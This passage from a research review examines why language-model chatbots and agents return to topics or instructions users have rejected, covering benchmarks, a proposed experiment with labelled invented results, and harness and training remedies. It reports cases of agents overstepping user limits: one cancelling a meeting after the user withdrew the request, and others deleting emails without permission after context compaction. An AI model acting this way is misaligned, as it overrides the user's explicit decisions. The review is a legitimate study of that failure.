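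After turn 40, Ye continued each saved session in three copies. Group A worked again in one copy, group C worked for the first time in another, and nothing changed in the third. After turn 65, Ye split each of the two changed copies into three in the same way. The unchanged copies serve as a baseline because they share the other copies' history up to the split.

To score an agent, Ye calculated the share of its lookup calls that went to the working group in each stretch after a possible change, then multiplied the shares:

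Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Here s₁ is the share in the first stretch and K is the number of stretches. An agent that always called one working tool and one broken tool would have a share of 0.5 in each stretch. Over three stretches it would score 0.5³, or 0.125, even if it completed every task.

GPT-5.5 behaved similarly. Its mean score was 0.14, but it completed between 69% and 100% of its tasks, depending on the sequence of changes. A turn counted as complete if at least one call reached a working tool and the agent handled the rest of the request properly. GPT-5.5 usually called a working tool, but called others alongside it.

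In the unchanged copies, where group B kept working after turn 40, GPT-5.5 still sent it only 52% of its calls, so spreading calls across several tools was mostly not a reaction to change. The share was also 52% when group A came back, and fell to 25% when group C took over. Without the unchanged copies as a baseline, a reader could easily mistake GPT-5.5's general habit of calling several tools for perseveration.

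DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better example of perseveration. It scored 0.82 when nothing changed after turn 40, 0.41 when group A came back and 0.38 when group C took over. In 12 of 16 sessions, it had settled on group B before group C took over. Whenever it failed to use group C in those sessions, it went back to group B. Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 had settled on group B in only two of 16 sessions, so perseveration on B can't explain most of its later failures.

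In two sessions, agents registered that their tools had failed but didn't try a new group of tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro had tried only group A when, after another round of failures, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning. It then drafted the email using times from a different kind of tool, without trying groups B or C. In the other session, mimo-v2.5 noted one failure after another but kept cycling through the tools it had already used.

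Ye also tried making the failures more obvious, with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's score went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's stayed at about 0.35. Ye ran only four or five sessions per model with the new message, but the results give no sign that the agents had overlooked the failures.

Some models improved much more when given an explicit policy, which was to keep using the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn.

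| Model | Score without the policy | Score with the policy | Turns without a working tool after a change to group C | The same, with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |

GPT-5.5's improvement is less impressive than it looks because the policy forbids mixing groups, the main cause of the low score. DeepSeek's improvement is better evidence that a model can have the information it needs and not act on it, because the policy contained no information about which tools worked. The policy was another instruction that had little effect on mimo-v2.5. The test can't show whether the model failed to connect the policy with the failures or made the connection and carried on anyway.

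A model's flexibility with tools may be a poor guide to how it treats a person's refusal, because a refusal is an instruction, while a broken tool is only evidence that the agent should do something else. In the three-phase audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro brought back the refused referral in 1.3% of conversations, the lowest rate of any chatbot.

### Noticing a change of topic

Sinha and colleagues asked models to label each user message in their spliced conversations as a new topic or a continuation, then list the earlier messages relevant to it. After a change of topic, the correct list was empty.

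GPT-4o mini often labelled a message as a new topic and, in the same reply, wrongly listed old messages as relevant to it. On casual chats between two people, its F1 score for spotting changes of topic was 0.81. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed changes and false alarms. A score of 0.81 requires catching at least 68% of the changes, yet the model listed earlier messages as relevant at every change.

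Making the topic change more obvious improved the label more than the list. When the user began with a phrase such as "switching gears", Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score on these chats rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Its over-carry rate, the share of topic changes at which it listed any old messages, fell only from 94.5% to 92.7%.

A model can also avoid carrying over old material without reliably noticing that the topic has changed. On factual questions, Phi-4 had an over-carry rate of only 0.2% but an F1 score of 0.37. Likewise, a low rate of returns in chat wouldn't prove that a model had registered the rejection.

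The reasoning models rarely carried old messages over on factual questions. In the casual chats, however, o3 still did so at 31% of topic changes, while GPT-4o did so at 3.6% without reasoning. Reasoning may help, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent this carryover. Most models were also worse at detecting topic changes that came later in the conversation, which is evidence that they sometimes miss them.

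The results show that a model can describe a conversation correctly and still select the wrong material from it. But these models are fairly old, the users didn't reject anything, and a model that lists a message as relevant might not use it in a reply. The prompt for the casual chats also asked for messages with a "consistent persona", which a model might have taken to include anything the same speaker had said.

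### Withdrawn instructions

Benchmarks in which a user withdraws an instruction are closer to the CV dialogue, and their results support both views. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) introduces a test of whether a requirement still affects a model's code after the user has withdrawn it. *StateWise* (2026) reports that the measure of this effect rose from 0.01 to 0.40 for one 8-billion-parameter model as the number of requirements grew. A model that loses track of requirements should do worse when there are more of them, so this result favours the view that models miss the withdrawal. It also suggests that models should easily handle a single rejection in a short conversation.

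Yang (2026) argues in *When Instructions Change* that models fail mainly because they lose track of which instructions are still in force. Yang trained Qwen3 models to begin their reasoning by writing down the current state of each instruction, such as active or revoked. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 6.4 to 12.7 points, with the largest gain for the largest model. But the training also rewarded correct answers directly, so the gain may not come only from tracking instructions. A written list could also help a model that knew about the withdrawal but wasn't acting on it, just as reasoning helped with the cards.

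By contrast, *Dead text or binding clause?* cites the DriftBench benchmark, in which models accurately restated requirements while violating them. This is called "knows-but-violates". In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a user told an agent to cancel a meeting, then noticed that it involved an outside partner and wrote "do not proceed with cancellation" in the same message. The agent cancelled the meeting. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since the withdrawal was only a sentence away from the request, but the agent may have been confused because the message began with "Yes, please cancel".

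Models probably do both. They lose track more often when a conversation is long or contains many instructions, and they sometimes fail to act on a change they can describe. It is still unknown how often each is the reason a chatbot returns to a rejected topic.

### A direct test

One experiment could measure that proportion and compare the four explanations. Every conversation would follow the CV dialogue, with two ordinary editing requests after the rejection and then the request about the education section. The researcher would write all the earlier assistant replies, so that each version differed from its comparison in only one respect. The assistant would always answer the user's reply to the suggestion with "Understood."

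The results in the last column of the table are invented. They show the share of 1,000 conversations in which the reply about the education section mentions meditation, in any words.

| Version | What the conversation contains | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised | A neutral exchange of the same length | 3% |
| Raised, not rejected | The suggestion, then "Thanks, let's move on to the dates" | 20% |
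| Rejected by name | The suggestion, then "Drop the meditation" | 12% |
| Rejected without the name | The suggestion, then "Drop that" | 11% |
| New topic supplied | The suggestion, then "Drop the meditation and give me formatting tips instead" | 5% |
| Suggestion paraphrased | "A few quiet minutes with your eyes closed", then "Drop the meditation" | 10% |
| Suggestion removed | A neutral reply, then "Drop the meditation" | 4% |

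The conversations should use different CVs and different sources of stress, because a thousand runs of one conversation would mostly measure that conversation's peculiarities. Researchers would need about 130 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 12%, and about 1,600 for a difference between 9% and 12%.

The next table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause. "Higher" and "lower" refer to the rate of mentions in the first version named in each row.

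| Comparison | Naming | Copying | Settled state | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, compared with never raised | Higher | Much higher | Higher, even many turns later | About the same |
| Rejected by name, compared with raised | Higher | Slightly lower | Lower at first, then recovering | Lower, but still high for habitual topics |
| Rejected by name, compared with "Drop that" | Higher | About the same | About the same | About the same |
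| New topic supplied, compared with rejected by name | About the same | About the same | Much lower | Lower only if the new topic replaces the closing tip |
| Suggestion paraphrased, compared with rejected by name | About the same | Fewer mentions of the word "meditation" | About the same | About the same |
| Suggestion removed, compared with rejected by name | About the same | Much lower | Lower | About the same |

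In the invented results, the rejection lowers the rate of returning to the topic from 20% to 12%. The results give little support to the naming explanation, because "Drop that" does not work significantly better than "Drop the meditation". Training alone would account for about 3 of the 12 points, since the topic comes up about 3% of the time when nobody has raised it.

Removing the assistant's earlier suggestion lowers the rate from 12% to 4%, so most of the effect comes from that suggestion. Paraphrasing it makes little difference, which would count against the simplest form of copying unless most of the mentions in that version repeated the phrase about quiet minutes. Supplying a new topic lowers the rate to 5%. This fits a settled state, but the formatting tips may only have taken the place of the meditation tip. Checking whether replies without a formatting tip still mention meditation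 would help separate these explanations.

The table can't separate every cause. For example, if a model had a trained habit of referring back to earlier topics, removing the suggestion would lower the rate, just as it would if the model were copying. The juggling test wouldn't help, because the habit would affect both topics.

### Asking the model what was rejected

The researcher would test whether the model had registered the rejection by copying each conversation up to the last request and replacing that request with the question "Which suggestions have I turned down?" The question needs a separate copy because it would remind the model of the rejection, which could change its reply about the education section.

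Suppose the model answers correctly in 97% of the copies of the version that rejects meditation by name. The 3% in which it fails can account for at most about 3 of the 12 points, so at least 9 would come from conversations in which the model could report the rejection but returned to the topic anyway. If the model answered correctly in only 60%, missing the rejection could explain every return. That result would weaken all four explanations, because missing the rejection would be a simpler one. The next step would be to test whether the model answered better in a shorter conversation.

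A correct answer shows only that the model can retrieve the rejection when asked. Morton and Munakata made a similar point about children, who may answer a question about the new rule correctly because the question creates no conflict with the old one. "Would I like a link to a mindfulness app?" would be a harder question, because the model has to apply the rejection to something it might otherwise recommend. A model that answers the first question correctly but gets this one wrong has registered the words of the rejection without recognizing what they cover.

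When a model shows its reasoning, researchers could also check whether the reasoning mentions the rejection. If it includes "the user doesn't want meditation" and the reply still offers a meditation tip, that would be strong evidence that the model registered the rejection but failed to act on it. Finding no mention of the rejection would be weaker evidence that the model missed it, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its reply.

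### Scoring the replies

If the reply about the education section includes the sentence "I've left out the meditation, as you asked," it counts as a return to the topic, but it also shows that the model registered the rejection. Graders should record apologies like this separately from replies that recommend meditation again, because combining the two would hide the distinction the test is meant to measure.

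*AFVE-Bench* (2026) measures a similar problem in revised texts. It considers only revisions that adopt the new approach and checks whether they still describe the old one. An assistant can likewise shorten the education section perfectly and still mention meditation, so the quality of the edit needs to be scored separately from whether the assistant mentions the rejected topic.

A model may return to the topic in new words, so graders could record whether each reply names meditation, whether it recommends the same activity in other words, and whether it gives other wellbeing advice. They should see only the final request and reply, because the earlier turns would reveal which version they are grading.

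Choosing final requests that clearly don't need the rejected topic is the easiest way to avoid relevant mentions of it. In a few extra conversations, the user should instead ask about the topic directly, as in "What was that about meditation?" A model that still refuses to discuss it has applied the rejection too broadly, and its low rate of returns elsewhere would be less impressive.

The user must also have actually rejected the topic. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) distinguishes between withdrawing evidence for an answer and showing that the answer is wrong. A user who says only "I don't have ten minutes a day" has ruled out one version of the suggestion, so an assistant that later offers a two-minute exercise may have understood the user correctly.

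## What the remedies do, and what they show about the cause

A remedy can work without addressing the cause. Software that blocks the word "meditation" keeps it out of the assistant's replies whether the cause was the user's wording, the assistant's own suggestion or its training. Comparing remedies reveals more about the cause, particularly when two remedies change the same conversation in slightly different ways. Users can change only their wording. Harness developers can also change the context or block certain words, and model developers can change the model's training.

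### Wording

If naming a topic keeps it active, users should do better by asking for something else, such as "Give me formatting tips", without mentioning meditation. No published experiment seems to have compared such redirection with a plain prohibition in chat. Castricato and colleagues combined the two by prompting a chatbot to avoid one subject and discuss another.

In *StateWise*, scripted users set formatting rules, such as writing in capitals, and later withdrew some of them. When each request came with an accurate list of only the rules still in force, Llama-3.1-8B went on following 14.8% of the withdrawn rules, about the same as with no list (13.0%). When the list also included the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the figure rose to 38.0%.

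This is some of the best evidence for the naming explanation. But a rule under a heading still looks like a rule, and the model may have lost track of which heading it was under. A neutral mention of the old rules would have helped separate these possibilities. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, a one-sentence note recording the withdrawal made an 8-billion-parameter model less likely to follow the old requirement, and a placebo note did not explain the effect. The stronger models in that study never followed withdrawn requirements, so the exact wording may matter mainly for small models.

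Asking a model to keep its own list of rules can make it worse at following them. When *StateWise* had the untrained Llama model list the current rules before each reply, the model followed more of the withdrawn rules (16.2%, up from 10.9%) and fewer of the active ones (58.7%, down from 79.3%). Only 0.3% of its lists were correct. Restating a rejection just before replying can help only if the model restates it accurately.

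### Rewriting the record of a failure

An agent's harness normally keeps a failed tool call and its error message in the context. In Gumaan's tests, this made small models more likely to write the same call again. Replacing the call with a short description of the mistake, such as a badly formatted argument, removed an average of 76% of this harmful effect across six models. On two of the models, a bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call rather than from describing the mistake.

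A standing instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the log-probability of repeating the call by 0.07 nats, which is within the margin of error. Gumaan links this to the difficulty of prohibitions that name what they forbid, but the instruction was general and did not add another copy of the call. The result is better evidence that a one-sentence instruction is too weak to outweigh a copying effect of more than 14 nats.

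Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks by itself under each arrangement.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both and added "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
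| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept both and blocked the failed text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used a description and blocked the failed text | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the same context always produced the same reply. Deletion restored the context that had led to the mistake, and the model made it again. The first failure in a run can't be a repeat, so repeats can make up at most 80% of the failures in a run with five, which suggests the model made hardly any new mistakes.

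These were also the model's own mistakes, so they were its first choices, whereas Gumaan had chosen the failed calls used in the earlier measurements. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but that the change must not be the failed call itself.

Deleting a rejected suggestion from the conversation would return the topic to its baseline rate, which is how often the model would raise it had it not already suggested it. The topic would not come back every time, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Deletion should therefore help more against copying than against a habit from training.

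None of the changes to the record increased the number of tasks solved. The "do not repeat" instruction increased it from 10 to 14 of the 24, although it did not clearly reduce repetition, and Gumaan does not offer a firm explanation. The model was very small, and 18% of the time it wrote ordinary prose when it should have written a tool call.

### Clearing the history

Wan and colleagues tested periodic deletion on eight kinds of simulated task, such as mazes and web navigation. They let the history grow to 12 rounds, cut it back to the latest round, and then let it grow again. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 points with this method, compared with 64.9 when they always kept the latest six rounds and 54.4 when they kept the whole history.

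Periodic clearing and the six-round window leave the model with about the same amount of history on average, so the amount alone does not explain the four-point difference. An occasional, almost clean start may let an agent stop imitating its recent moves. That fits both the copying explanation and the idea of a settled state that only a large disturbance can end. Unlike in Gumaan's test, clearing the context did not force these agents to repeat their last mistake, because they sampled their moves.

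The advantage of clearing over the window ranged from 5.1 points for GPT-4o mini to 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a summary of the deleted rounds did not improve the average for any of the three models. But GPT-4o mini did better with its full history on two of the eight tasks, presumably because the clearing had removed something those tasks required.

### Leaving out the assistant's replies

Huang and colleagues removed different parts of real conversations and had GPT-5 compare the replies that four models then wrote. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text, and keeping only the latest exchange often did about as well. Both methods used roughly an eighth of the context. Quality fell modestly when the models saw every user message but none of the assistant's replies, and fell much more when they saw only the current message.

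When a user has rejected a topic, keeping only the user's messages removes the model's suggestion and leaves the rejection. In the CV dialogue, the input would still include the user's mention of stress and "Drop the meditation", without the model's paragraph recommending ten minutes a day. But if the user had said "Drop that", the remaining messages would not show what "that" meant.

The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for errors carried over from earlier replies, and it found them in 14%. The most common kind, with 39 cases, was "intent override", in which the model keeps to the content or approach of an earlier reply despite what the user has just said. This category includes ignoring new details as well as returning to something the user has rejected, so the count doesn't show how often the model did the latter.

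Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 replies that had shown the three most common kinds of error. The judge no longer found a carried-over error in any of them. This suggests that length did not cause the errors, but the test is weaker than it looks, because a model can hardly carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the 96 might also have had no carried-over error if regenerated with the original history, and regenerating them that way would have shown how many.

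The team trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 needed its earlier replies, and left them out when it didn't. GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% as many tokens.

Leaving out the assistant's earlier replies doesn't always stop a model from returning to a rejected topic. The scripts in *Dead text or binding clause?* contain only user messages, yet the 8-billion-parameter model still wrote code for withdrawn requirements. Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which the user states a task, proposes a change and rejects it, all in one message. Mean accuracy across eight models was 84.2%, compared with 91.7% for the task alone. The extra text may have caused some of that drop, but copying can't have, because there was no earlier reply to copy.

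### Keeping a note of the rejection

Wan and colleagues' agents kept their instructions in the system prompt, so clearing the history could not remove them. In a chat, the user's rejection is part of the history. A harness that kept only the latest exchange would delete "Drop the meditation" along with the suggestion, and the assistant could recommend meditation again if the user then mentioned stress.

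Compaction, in which a harness replaces old turns with a summary, often loses such instructions too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions.

The agent disobeyed in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%), compared with 8% of the sessions where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction in the user's next message reduced the total number of violations from 30 to 13, but some agents evidently still went on with the deletions that the summary described as their task.

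Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Forced compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of long-context models, so a developer who watches only those scores could easily miss the loss.

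Wang and colleagues solved most of this problem by extracting the user's standing instructions separately and adding them to the end of the summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. A harness could do the same in the CV dialogue, as the table shows.

| What the model reads with the request about the education section | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | The suggestion is still there to copy |
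| The user's messages only | A rejection such as "Drop that" loses its meaning |
| The latest exchange only | The rejection is gone |
| The latest exchange and "The user rejected meditation" | The note names the topic |
| The latest exchange and "The user wants CV edits, without wellbeing tips" | The note covers more than the user rejected |

The last version seems safest for a small model, given the *StateWise* result. It could include "unless the user asks for them or may be in danger". For a stronger model, the more exact note is probably better, because the user never rejected every kind of wellbeing advice.

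### Blocking words

A harness with access to the model's token probabilities can stop the model from writing a particular phrase. When the model has repeated all but the last token of a failed call, Gumaan's version sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would rule out every call that begins the same way, including the correct one. Gumaan's block made exact repeats much rarer without adding text to the context.

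One run shows how little such a block may change. Without the block, the model made the same file-writing call, with a badly formatted argument, five times. With the block, it kept the mistake but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so no two calls were identical. This is also weak evidence for copying, since the model took the extra text from its context.

A topic is harder to block than a tool call. To block meditation, the harness would need to list "meditate" and "meditating" as well as "meditation", and the assistant could still recommend a few quiet minutes with closed eyes. Blocking sentences it had already used would not stop Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reworded its crisis referral every time.

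Rana suggests that some prohibitions may need a filter that checks the finished reply. Another model could act as the filter, recognising the forbidden idea in new words and triggering a rewrite, though this would add some delay. Candussio and colleagues describe a more direct approach, which suppresses the internal representation of a forbidden concept while the model writes, and so at least targets ideas instead of spellings. But we would learn little about the cause from a filter that works, because it would catch the rejected topic whatever had made the model return to it.

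### Training a model to avoid a named topic

In 2024, Castricato and colleagues introduced Direct Principle Feedback to teach a model to avoid whatever topic its prompt forbids. Training a separate model for each forbidden topic would have been far too expensive.

They first had GPT-4 list everyday subjects and about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model wrote conversations about one member of a pair in which the chatbot eventually mentioned the other. That model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. The finished dataset contained 162,000 conversations, each with the original reply marked as worse and the revision as better.

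The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. For each pair,

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_better − Δ_worse))

where Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began and σ is the function in Rana's formula. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and Castricato and colleagues used 0.5. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the better reply gains 1 nat and the worse one loses 1, the loss falls to 0.31.

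When the prompt prohibited a topic, the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned it in 36% of test conversations before training and 17% after. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 34% to 15%, close to GPT-4's 13%. Without the prohibition, both trained models still mentioned the topic in 34% of conversations, so they had learned to obey the prompt rather than avoid such topics in general. The test pairs were not in the training data, so the skill also carried over to new topics.

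The prompt named the forbidden topic both before and after training, so the effect of naming it must depend heavily on what the model has learned to do with the name. But the researchers cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the topic, so the models never practised dropping something they had suggested themselves, as the assistant must in the CV dialogue.

### Training a model to imitate itself less

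Wan and colleagues call their training method Context Preference Learning. At each step of a task, the model chooses one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the latest six rounds. The harness carries out the action based on the full history, so the history fills with the moves of an agent prone to imitating itself. After at least 20 steps, the researchers collect the pairs in which the two actions differ, about 1,000 for each kind of task.

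Training uses the DPO loss, with the short-history action as the better choice:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(a_short | C_short) − Δ(a_long | C_short)])

Here a_short and a_long are the two actions, and C_short is the six-round history. The model reads only this short history when training compares the actions. The method assumes that a longer history makes imitation worse, so nobody checks which action works better. Training adjusts about 0.4% of the model's parameters.

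| History the agent reads | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Latest six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

Qwen improved by 2.5 to 4.6 points and Llama hardly at all. In Qwen, attention to matching positions in earlier replies fell by about 11%, more than attention to those replies as a whole. The training therefore seems to have weakened imitation in particular, which supports the copying explanation for Qwen. Llama's results give little reason to expect the same of other models.

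The method could also do harm in chat, because a reply written from only the latest six rounds can't reflect a rejection that came earlier. If the model is always trained to favor that reply, it may learn to pay less attention to the user's old objections as well as to its own old suggestions. A developer could avoid this by keeping every rejection in the short history.

### Training on withdrawn requests

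Much of the recent training for long conversations deals with users who reveal a task gradually. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), for example, simulates whole conversations and rewards models for answering accurately and for holding back when appropriate. This may discourage the early guesses that models later build on, but it does not teach them what to do when a user takes something back.

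Chen and colleagues trained directly on rejected proposals, using two copies of the same model. They gave the teacher a single message containing the task as it stood after the user's decision, with no trace of the rejected proposal. They gave the student the full conversation. As the student generated its answer, training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns to answer as if it had been given only the updated task.

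This raised mean accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1% across four models. The gain was smaller after a rejected proposal, where accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, and ordinary training on example answers did slightly better (39.1%). Accuracy in uninterrupted conversations rose more, so the gap between the two kinds of conversation grew from 14.6 to 20.9 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics after a rejection fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. The method evidently improved performance in long conversations but did little to address rejection itself.

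*StateWise* reports a clearer success. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on replies that followed every active rule and no withdrawn one. They then added a short round of DPO on 931 pairs. The worse reply followed a withdrawn rule in most pairs and broke an active rule in the rest. The table gives results for 300 test conversations, which included some kinds of rule absent from the training data.

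| Version of the model | Withdrawn rules still followed | Active rules followed | Conversations with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.0% | 79.9% | 29.0% |
| After training on good examples | 24.6% | 85.3% | 32.7% |
| After adding both kinds of pair | 9.4% | 83.4% | 37.0% |
| After adding only pairs about active rules | 28.4% | 88.1% | 31.7% |
| After adding only pairs about withdrawn rules | 14.2% | 82.7% | 34.3% |

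Good examples made the model better at following rules, including those the user had withdrawn. On familiar kinds of rule, it listed the active and withdrawn rules perfectly before 92% of its replies, but still followed 25.8% of the withdrawn ones. The preference pairs reduced the share of withdrawn rules it followed to 4.2% without making the lists more accurate, so failure to identify withdrawn rules was not this model's main problem.

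The result also supports the idea that ordinary training often lacks a signal against returning to old material. Showing the model a bad reply beside a good one provided that signal, but removing bad replies from the examples did not. The benefit disappeared when the researchers swapped the labels on half the pairs, so it did not come from extra training.

In a second training run, the final rate was similar (9.7%), but the improvement over the untrained model could have been due to chance. All the rules were about formatting, and the user had proposed them. A suggestion that the assistant makes unprompted may be harder to train away, because the habit that produced it can produce it again even when nothing in the conversation prompts it.

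### Costs

The *StateWise* training made the model worse at following instructions in general. Its score on a standard test of single requests fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the weights of the trained and untrained models raised the score to 70.6%, but the model then followed 15.2% of withdrawn rules, no better than before training.

A remedy can also keep an assistant silent after the user has changed their mind. In some of Castricato and colleagues' test conversations, the user asks directly about the forbidden topic, and the correct response is still to avoid it. That suits a company that wants its chatbot to stay off a subject, but not a user who has rejected a topic and can take that back at any time. A model trained only on such cases might refuse to answer "What was that about meditation?" The training data should therefore include conversations in which the user reopens the topic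 and answering is better than staying silent.

Deleting the suggestion creates the same problem in another way, because the assistant can't explain something that is no longer in its context. The harness could store the full conversation, leave the suggestion out of the context during editing, and restore the relevant part when the user mentions the topic again.

The most serious risk is that a remedy will suppress safety advice. If a user rejects a crisis referral and later says something new and alarming, a block on "crisis line" would stop the assistant from giving the number when it was needed. A note asking for no wellbeing tips could have a similar effect if the model applied it too broadly. Developers should test each remedy on conversations where the user's situation becomes dangerous. They should count missing advice separately from unwanted returns, because a remedy that also suppressed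 needed advice would score well if the test counted only returns.
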